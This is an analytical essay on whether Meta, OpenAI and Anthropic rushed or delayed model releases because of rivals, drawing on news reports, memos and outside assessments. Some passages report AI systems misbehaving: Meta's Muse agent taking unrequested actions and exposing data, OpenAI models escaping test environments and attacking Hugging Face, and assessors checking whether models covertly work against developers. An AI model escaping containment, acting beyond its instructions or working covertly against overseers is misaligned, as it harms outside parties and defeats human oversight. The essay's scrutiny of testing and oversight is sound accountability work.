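The next delay is more clearly connected to competitors. Meta hired Alexandr Wang in June 2025 to lead its AI work, and his team developed a model internally called Avocado. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the model's release from that month to at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* summarises the report, which cited three people. In internal tests, Avocado had done worse than leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini for their own products.

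A Reuters source said Avocado's performance fell between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and that this was delaying the launch until May or June. The two reports agree on the reason, though the Reuters source may have been one of the Times's three. If they are right, Avocado was a reactive release that competition slowed, since Meta delayed it because of models its rivals had already released.

Meta then launched the model on 8 April under the name Muse Spark. That was about three weeks later than the original plan and at least three weeks earlier than the revised one. Understanding AI (2026) dates the end of pre-training to no later than December, which left at least 14 weeks for further training and testing. The team may have improved the model faster than it expected, or Meta may have accepted a weaker model than it had wanted. Fortune judged from Meta's own benchmark results that Muse Spark was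 competitive with the leading models on many tasks but did not surpass them across the board. Meta had spent billions of dollars on Wang's team, and The Information commented that "any meaningful delay would have been a disaster", so Meta had a strong reason not to wait until May.

For the second time in a year, Meta had released a model sooner than a report of delays had led people to expect, as Google did with Gemini in December 2023. Reports of delays are better evidence that a company had planned an earlier release than of when the model will come out.

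Meta released Muse Spark early to users of its own apps but was slower to let other companies build products with it. Wang had promised in April that developers would get access "soon", but Meta repeatedly postponed it and had no date as of 2 June, according to the Journal's sources. Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) reported Meta's reply that it was already testing access with some partners and looked forward to releasing it that month.

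Meta released its Muse Wonder models on 12 October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*), the day before Google began giving Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers. Google had unveiled that model two weeks earlier, so Meta knew it was coming. But only the dates connect the two launches, and they don't show that Meta chose its day because of Google's release.

The accounts of Meta's AI agent, also called Muse, conflict in the same way as those of Llama 4. An agent carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). He was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. His reason was that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their products safe, and a voluntary delay conveniently supported that argument.

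In October a Russian business news site reported nearly the opposite. Монахова wrote in *Цукерберг требовал ускорить запуск ИИ-агента Muse* that Zuckerberg had demanded an earlier launch although the agent made mistakes in tests and was unsafe for users. Both accounts could be true if he first postponed Muse and then lost patience. The claim that he rushed the launch would need support from someone who received the order, or from the test results Meta had at the time.

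The evidence that the agent had faults after its release is stronger. Employees wrote in internal posts that Muse was taking actions nobody had asked for, and worried that it might be mixing up different people's conversations and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). The posts make it more believable that Meta released Muse before it was ready, but they don't show that it did so because of a competitor.

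## OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3: what executives said and what leaked

In January 2025, Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI would hurry releases because of a competitor, which chief executives rarely do. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that alarm about DeepSeek's cheap R1 model sent some technology and energy shares tumbling on Monday 27 January. That night Altman praised R1 on X and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. According to The Hill, he called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases."

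Less than four months earlier, OpenAI had told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Altman's post is hard to reconcile with that, unless he meant that OpenAI would get models ready sooner by assigning more people to them.

### Which release moved

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model built for harder reasoning problems, on 31 January, four days after Altman's post. Based on the post and the date alone, o3-mini would seem to be the first of the releases he had promised to bring forward.

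But OpenAI had already announced roughly that date. In December 2024 it said it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the larger o3 shortly after, according to Quartz. On 17 January, ten days before his post about DeepSeek, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", Windows Central (2025) reported. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 31 January, two weeks later.

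The "couple of weeks" Altman gave on 17 January could have stretched into early February, so DeepSeek may have brought o3-mini's release forward by a few days. It probably didn't reduce the model's outside testing, because in the same post Altman thanked the external safety researchers who had tested it.

OpenAI said in December that the full o3 would follow "shortly after" o3-mini, but released it about 11 weeks after o3-mini, on 16 April. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as under pressure from DeepSeek and other competitors at the time of the launch. That pressure could have brought o3 forward only if OpenAI had postponed it to a date later than 16 April, and nobody has reported such a date.

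Of the two models with a public schedule before Altman's post, one arrived on time and the other months late. Altman didn't name the releases he meant. They may have been smaller products whose dates OpenAI had never announced, or he may have changed his mind. The promise was also easy to make on a day when investors were worried about American AI companies, because nobody could check it without knowing which releases he meant. The post is good evidence that Altman wanted people to see OpenAI responding to DeepSeek, but it gives little reason to think OpenAI moved any particular date.

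### Testing time before o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. GPT-4 was tested for six months.

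City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The same tester's word "reckless" later appeared in a lawsuit about GPT-4o. Semafor, in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), and several other outlets also carried the story, but they all relied on the Financial Times.

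The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The article's summary doesn't mention DeepSeek, the one competitor Altman had publicly promised to respond to. The sources described general competition, which can lead a company to shorten all its tests without moving any single launch to beat a particular rival.

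Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while "days" was how long particular people had with a newer model. Quartz reported that OpenAI had invited outside researchers in December to apply to test o3 and o3-mini, so some of them may have had a version of o3 for months.

Another complaint was that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training, instead of the final version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. If so, testing them made little difference, but if later training changed how a model behaved, the results described a version the public never used. OpenAI could settle the matter by running the same tests on both versions and publishing the results.

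OpenAI had committed to checking whether people could misuse its models after giving them extra training, for example to help develop biological weapons. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. A tight schedule could explain the gap, but so could the expense of the special datasets and outside experts these tests need.

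Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that no standard required the extra-training tests. These replies defend the shorter testing more than they deny it, and together with the eight sources they are strong evidence that OpenAI spent less time on testing than it used to. There is much less evidence that it cut short a test it had planned for o3, and none of these accounts identifies anyone the model harmed as a result.

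Like Llama 4, o3 seems to have been late and rushed. It came out months after its announced date, but people who tested OpenAI's models around then thought they had too little time for testing.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. About two weeks later, on Monday 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red. The Information reported it first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) had its own sources for the memo, and the Financial Times also cited it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*. The memo's existence is about as certain as it can be unless the full text is published.

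Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising, AI shopping agents, and Pulse, which gives users a personalised morning update. These delays are the best-documented schedule changes in the episode. A competitor's success led OpenAI to delay several products so that it could put more resources into ChatGPT, its top priority.

OpenAI may have been less alarmed than the label "code red" suggests. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Chen was speaking two weeks after the memo leaked and had reason to make the code red sound routine. But if he was right, the declaration alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was behaving unusually.

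Altman told staff in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported this from The Information's account.

Later that week, Tom Warren reported in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to Tuesday 9 December because of competitors. According to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following 'code red' declaration*, Warren's sources said the model was ready and should close the gap that Gemini 3 had opened. OpenAI released it on Thursday 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1, which had come three months after GPT-5.

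Unlike most stories about rushed launches, Warren's report appeared before the launch and described both an earlier plan and the reason it changed. GPT-4o's safety testers, by contrast, never said when OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model.

The leaked memo had already revealed that a model was coming that week, so anyone who read the news could have guessed the launch date almost as well as the sources, who came within two days of it. Warren's account is valuable for its claim that OpenAI had originally planned to launch later in December, which the launch on the 11th can't confirm.

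The Information reported the same week that Chen had told colleagues in late November about a model code-named Garlic and said OpenAI wanted to release a version as soon as possible, according to one person. The outlet took this to mean a release by early 2026, and treated Garlic as separate from the reasoning model that Altman was about to launch. But a later story in the same publication said Garlic was the internal name for GPT-5.2, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. If there was only one model, it came out sooner than The Information expected. However, "early 2026" was the outlet's guess, so it can't be treated as OpenAI's own schedule.

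### Whether OpenAI's denial fits the leak

On launch day Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for "many months". According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives went further and rejected the idea that Gemini 3 had prompted GPT-5.2 at all.

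Simo's denial is compatible with Warren's report. Warren attributed the change of date to competitors, while Simo denied that the code red caused it. Altman's memo announced the code red and the coming release together, so the release may well have been scheduled already. Gemini 3 could have caused both the code red and the change of date. In that case, OpenAI would have moved the launch in the second half of November, before declaring the code red on 1 December, and Simo's denial would be true.

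The broader denial does conflict with Warren's report if "response" includes the choice of date. The executives supported the denial by saying that OpenAI had spent months on GPT-5.2 and works on several models at once. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI built the model in three weeks to beat Google, but it doesn't explain why the model came out on a particular day. A company can spend months on a model and still release it early because of a competitor.

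OpenAI also said that some early customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had completed the model before the code red. OpenAI could still have completed it after Google released Gemini 3, which was already out on 20 November, three weeks before GPT-5.2 launched. The customers may also have been testing an unfinished version.

If anything, these facts make it more plausible that OpenAI brought the launch forward. A chief executive can easily do that with a model customers are already using, whereas he can't finish a model by ordering staff to hurry. OpenAI's denial is very weak evidence, because the company had good reason to deny rushing whether or not it had done so. As Axios noted, it faced several lawsuits that accused it of rushing models to market despite the risks.

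Any change to the release date was small. Companies seldom launch important products in Christmas week, so the last practical date in December was probably Friday the 19th, eight days after the actual release. If OpenAI had planned to release around Wednesday the 17th, the difference would be about six days.

Warren also warned that OpenAI's dates often move because of development problems, limited server capacity or leaks, any of which could explain why GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th instead of the 9th. The warning also slightly weakens his account, because OpenAI might have changed the original December date for one of these reasons, and sources who had just read Altman's memo might have assumed that Google was responsible. But the sources were describing a plan still in progress, and their account matches what Altman had told staff about Gemini 3. OpenAI probably brought GPT-5.2 forward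 by about a week, with Google's model as a main reason.

There is less evidence about testing, and no one has named a test that OpenAI shortened or skipped. Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it, which could mean making its answers better, safer or both (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed, and said the model was safer than its predecessors in almost every respect, including how it handled self-harm and emotional dependence. On launch day, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, but the deaths happened before GPT-5.2 came out, so the timing of its release can't have caused them.

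In both episodes, the evidence points against what OpenAI's executives said. Altman announced after R1 that he would bring releases forward, but the known dates show almost no sign that he did. After Gemini 3, his colleagues denied that a rival had affected the release, but the leaks suggest that one had.

### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming, within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* that OpenAI's release came second.

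Accounts differ on which company was responding to the other. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Unveils Powerful GPT-5.3 Codex Minutes After Anthropic’s Own Launch*, OpenAI and Anthropic had "reportedly" both planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. The article doesn't identify an insider. An account carried by OODA Loop attributes the timing to OpenAI, describing its announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. That account also puts the launch on Wednesday, a day too early.

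If Anthropic did move its launch, Opus 4.6 was strictly a reactive release, but it would otherwise have come out only 15 minutes later. Cutting 15 minutes from safety testing would have made no meaningful difference. A more interesting possibility is that one company chose the day because of the other, but neither account has evidence for that.

A same-day launch is less remarkable than it looks. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of 19 notable models a year, about 7% of working days have an OpenAI launch. If Anthropic releases seven models a year on working days picked at random, the chance that at least one falls on the same day as an OpenAI launch is

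1 − (1 − 19/261)^7 ≈ 0.41.

The two companies also launched on the same day on 22 September and 7 October 2026. At their 2025 release rates, the chance of three or more shared days in a year would be only about 1%. But if both companies had doubled their pace, the chance would be about 33%. OpenAI's October launch also involved a new interface, which a count of models would exclude. The shared dates therefore suggest deliberate timing but don't establish it.

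To time a launch to the minute against a rival's, a company has to know the rival's plans, and one way it might learn them is through shared customers. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Bank of New York tested GPT-5.5 before its release and also had early access to models from rivals such as Anthropic. Such customers usually promise confidentiality, and there is no evidence that this bank told anyone. But launch dates become harder to keep secret as more businesses test several companies' models in advance.

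### Launch dates later in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, a week after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, as BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 to Challenge Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7* pointed out. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* presented the model as OpenAI's response to months of losing business customers to Anthropic. That plausibly explains why OpenAI wanted a better model, but not why it chose that date, and neither article quotes an insider who explains the timing.

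The Bank of New York had been testing GPT-5.5 "in recent weeks", so OpenAI had probably finished most of the work before Opus 4.7 came out. GPT-5.5 came out only six weeks after GPT-5.4, and a company that releases models that often will regularly follow a rival by a few days. Anthropic had released its previous Opus model ten weeks before Opus 4.7, so a date picked at random over such a period would have had a one in ten chance of falling in the week after an Opus release. Counting releases by Google, Meta and xAI would considerably raise the chance of following some rival within a week.

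OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers first and delayed access for developers until it had done more safety work. OpenAI could therefore keep to its release date while it continued to test the riskier part of the release, as with GPT-4o's voice features. The delay may simply reflect different risks, because developers can run a model at large scale and without ChatGPT's safeguards.

The best evidence suggests that the US government influenced GPT-5.6's release date. Altman told staff at a meeting in June that OpenAI would first release the model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. This is the same kind of evidence as the code red memo,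 except that here Altman gave the reason for the schedule itself.

The wider release came in July, on the same day as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If several companies are waiting for approval from the same officials, their models may come out together even if no company is timing its release around the others.

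Most of what is known about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, also concerns government decisions. Within days the administration barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, according to a report on the same Sherwood News page as Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. The report explains why the model was withdrawn, but not why Anthropic released it when it did.

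OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The comparison shows which competitor OpenAI wanted customers to think of, but it doesn't explain the timing, because a company would make such a comparison on any launch day. Reuters' report that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra is the closest thing to an inside account of a launch that autumn, but it did not identify any release date that Anthropic had changed.

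### The cost of staying on schedule

The most serious evidence of haste at OpenAI in 2026 came from a New York Times report of 29 September, quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The Times, which had viewed messages, reported that two employees had emailed top executives because they feared that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The workers said OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

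Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, subtitled his post "They raced ahead, anyway". The passage he reproduced doesn't mention a competitor or suggest that OpenAI had moved a date, since the executives wanted to keep the one they had. They may have set that date with Anthropic or Google in mind, but they could equally have promised it to customers or investors.

However, this is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the disputes over GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The employees identified a weakness in advance, the executives cited the schedule as their reason for continuing, and the models then did damage during the kind of testing the employees had worried about. Better monitoring might have caught the models before they reached Hugging Face. To show that it would have, investigators would need to compare the safeguards the employees wanted with a record of how the models got out. Because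 the damage came during testing, before any release, a later launch date would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time to improve its monitoring.

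## Releases that companies held back, and who can now check the reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back working models and given safety as the reason. These cases are evidence that the companies care about more than beating each other, but only if the stated reason is true. Companies gain from seeming careful, so their explanations for a delay need as much checking as an anonymous account of a rushed launch.

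As with haste, someone who says that a company held a model back for safety is making four claims: that the release date moved, that a safety worry was the reason, that the company spent the extra time on safety work, and that waiting prevented harm. The last is even harder to show than harm from haste, because there is no injury to point to.

A company's claim that it delayed a model for safety is weak evidence by itself, because safety is also a good excuse for a late product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies cite safety for 90% of the delays that safety worries caused and for 50% of the delays that had another main cause. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so if we start with a 50% chance that safety was the real reason, the company's claim raises it to 64%. An explanation deserves more weight if the company gave it before anyone knew how things would turn out, or if giving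 it harmed the company's interests.

### Claude in 2022

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company kept the first Claude for safety research in 2022 and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic published this explanation on 8 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. By then, Anthropic's failure to launch first could look like a blunder or a sacrifice, and the company had an obvious interest in people seeing it as a sacrifice. No planned launch date from 2022 has come to light, so there is no evidence that Anthropic postponed a scheduled launch.

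Some evidence from outside the company supports Anthropic's account. Karen Hao found that Anthropic had no imminent release planned when the rumour about its chatbot reached OpenAI. Some people who talked with Anthropic's leaders around that time later recalled getting the impression that the company would release only models slightly behind the best available. Those conversations took place before ChatGPT's success gave Anthropic a reason to explain why it had held back, but the recollections came afterwards.

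Money may also have affected the timing. A commenter on an Effective Altruism forum, writing from memory under *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, said that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before an investment by Google. If the order is right, Anthropic may have started deploying Claude because it needed revenue or a new investor. This would better explain why Anthropic stopped waiting than why it had waited, although a company with a generous backer loses less by waiting.

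Anthropic says it waited to release Claude until others had nearly caught up, so its rivals' progress determined the timing. The company could have been both showing restraint and reacting to competitors.

Holding Claude back may not have slowed anyone else down either. In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one person gave Anthropic credit for passing up the investment and publicity that an early launch would have brought. Another replied that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, but thought there was only about a 30% chance that ChatGPT owed much of its development to someone seeing or hearing about a demo. This is guesswork, but a competitor can react to a model that the public has never seen.

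### OpenAI's open-weight model

In summer 2025 OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model in years, which anyone could download and run. Altman announced one delay in June and another in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he said in July that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He confirmed that the launch had been planned for the following week, but gave no new date. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

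There is better evidence that this date moved than there is for almost any launch that critics have called rushed, because the chief executive publicly stated the old plan. He also gave the reason for the change before the release, when he didn't yet know how long the tests would take.

The reason is plausible whether or not one trusts Altman. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, pointed out that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies. People can also train a downloaded model further, including to remove its safeguards. Three months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was running tests for that kind of misuse only on older, less capable models. If OpenAI had not yet done those tests properly, it had good reason to want more time.

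The main alternative explanation for OpenAI's delay is that the product wasn't ready. Meta was postponing Behemoth over its performance at about the same time. *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* (Phillips) presented the delay as a sign of how hard it was to keep up with Chinese companies that release open models. If gpt-oss compared badly with their models, OpenAI had reason to keep working on it whatever the safety tests found. Clark called the model "phenomenal", but a research leader would probably have praised it either way.

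These explanations can be true together, since engineers can improve a model while others test it. Altman and Clark both spoke for the company, and neither article quotes an independent insider. A list of the tests that OpenAI ran after the planned launch date would show how much of the three weeks went to safety.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. It called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. A consortium that included Amazon Web Services would use it to repair important programs before attackers had anything similar. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model's capabilities, the first time it had published such a report without releasing the model commercially.

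Anthropic gave its reason when it announced the restriction. In a passage Willison quotes, it also said that before it could lift the restriction it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less risky Opus model. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations.

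Anthropic therefore did roughly what it had said it would do, but quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised that in less than three months the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly. If Anthropic tried out the safeguards on Opus 4.7, which came out in mid-April, it had less than eight weeks of experience with them before it released Fable 5.

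Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's reason for delaying Mythos. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and the people who maintain the affected software can tell whether a reported flaw is real. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the security risk was credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off, but he had no special knowledge of Anthropic's motives.

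Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos to everyone. It charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. Anthropic also got a lot of publicity for withholding a model as too dangerous to sell. But if capacity had been the only reason, it would probably have offered access to the customers who would pay most. It chose organisations that could fix software, which fits the security reason better, even if some of them were also important business partners.

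In both of Anthropic's cases, the company believed its model was ahead of what the public could use. A company in that position loses least by waiting, because it can still compete by selling a weaker model. OpenAI had more to lose by delaying its open-weight model, because people could already download strong models from Chinese companies. Its delay is therefore better evidence that something mattered more to the company than speed, though that may have been quality rather than safety.

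### Delayed releases and paused training

OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a safety reason even when a company gives it promptly. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The Otago Daily Times put "scraps" in its headline, but OpenAI had announced only a delay.

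The next day, AI executives were due to discuss these problems with President Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. Closeness in time is no better evidence of motive here than it is for launches, so it doesn't show that OpenAI timed the announcement to look responsible. OpenAI's developer conference was also the next day, and a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have preferred to open it with a new model.

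A shortage of computing capacity is a more serious alternative explanation. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan earlier that month because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its servers. A more persistent model would probably work longer on each task and need still more computing power. No insider has said that a capacity shortage caused the delay.

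OpenAI had also paused training, which is a different decision from delaying a release. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had already paused some training in August, after another unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

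A company can keep launching finished models while it pauses training, as OpenAI did with two launches on 22 September, two days into the 11-day pause. A pause of that length mainly affects models still in training, and may delay them by less than 11 days if staff can do other necessary work in the meantime. This pause also covered evaluations, so it could have held up the last tests of a nearly finished model, but OpenAI did not give that as the reason for delaying GPT-6.1.

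The same capacity shortage gave OpenAI a reason to pause training, because computers not used for training can sometimes serve customers instead. Altman was already discussing a voluntary slowdown with staff by 11 September, before the escape. Still, the pause began on the day of an incident that embarrassed the company, so a safety motive is easier to believe here than for most delays.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where "the bar" is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but release decisions have the same problem. If OpenAI had published the threshold and GPT-6.1's score beforehand, anyone could have seen whether the model missed it.

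### What METR can see at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could learn about release decisions only from leaks, lawsuits and what companies chose to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, one of the outside groups that had tested GPT-4o, access similar to its own employees'. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

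METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Launch schedules are relevant to this work, though not an obvious part of it, because a schedule affects safety practices when it limits the time for testing. People with this much access would probably hear about a dispute over a launch date. They could also see the planned date before a rival's announcement changed it, which reporters have almost never done.

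METR's first reports after the announcement show how useful such access can be, and how little of the evidence may reach the public. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in a private version of the same document that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing a company's explanation for a launch date would require the same kind of comparison between its private and public statements.

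METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For that assessment, it could redact anything non-public, a broader power than the one it described in October. Those terms would have let it remove a launch schedule, which is non-public and useful to competitors. Removing one would be harder if the narrower categories it described in October apply.

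In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to the people it assesses. METR discloses that it has such ties and that it shares a building with some AI company employees. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop a rushed launch. They matter less for finding out what happened, because the dates in a schedule are the same whoever reads them, although reviewers with friends at a company may be slower to publish something embarrassing about it.

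### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor has a specific assignment, and none of the assignments covers how OpenAI chooses release dates.

| Assessor | Assignment | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
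| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

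Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

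The ban on publishing about internal-only models would matter most for releases like those in this section. If OpenAI held back a model and cited a failed safety test as the reason, Transluce might see the result but could not tell the public while the model remained internal. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Much of what people know about release dates comes from such conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had moved a launch because of Google, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document to publish that. If OpenAI declined to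 confirm something, Apollo could still report that it had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI also now requires an internal review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. These reviews should leave dated records of when OpenAI considered a model ready, which would help show whether it delayed a release because the model failed a test or because it wanted a better launch date. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the reviews as part of OpenAI's own safeguards, so outsiders would still need permission to read the records. Transluce's agreement includes some of the written safety arguments, so Transluce may learn more about release decisions than its assignment suggests.
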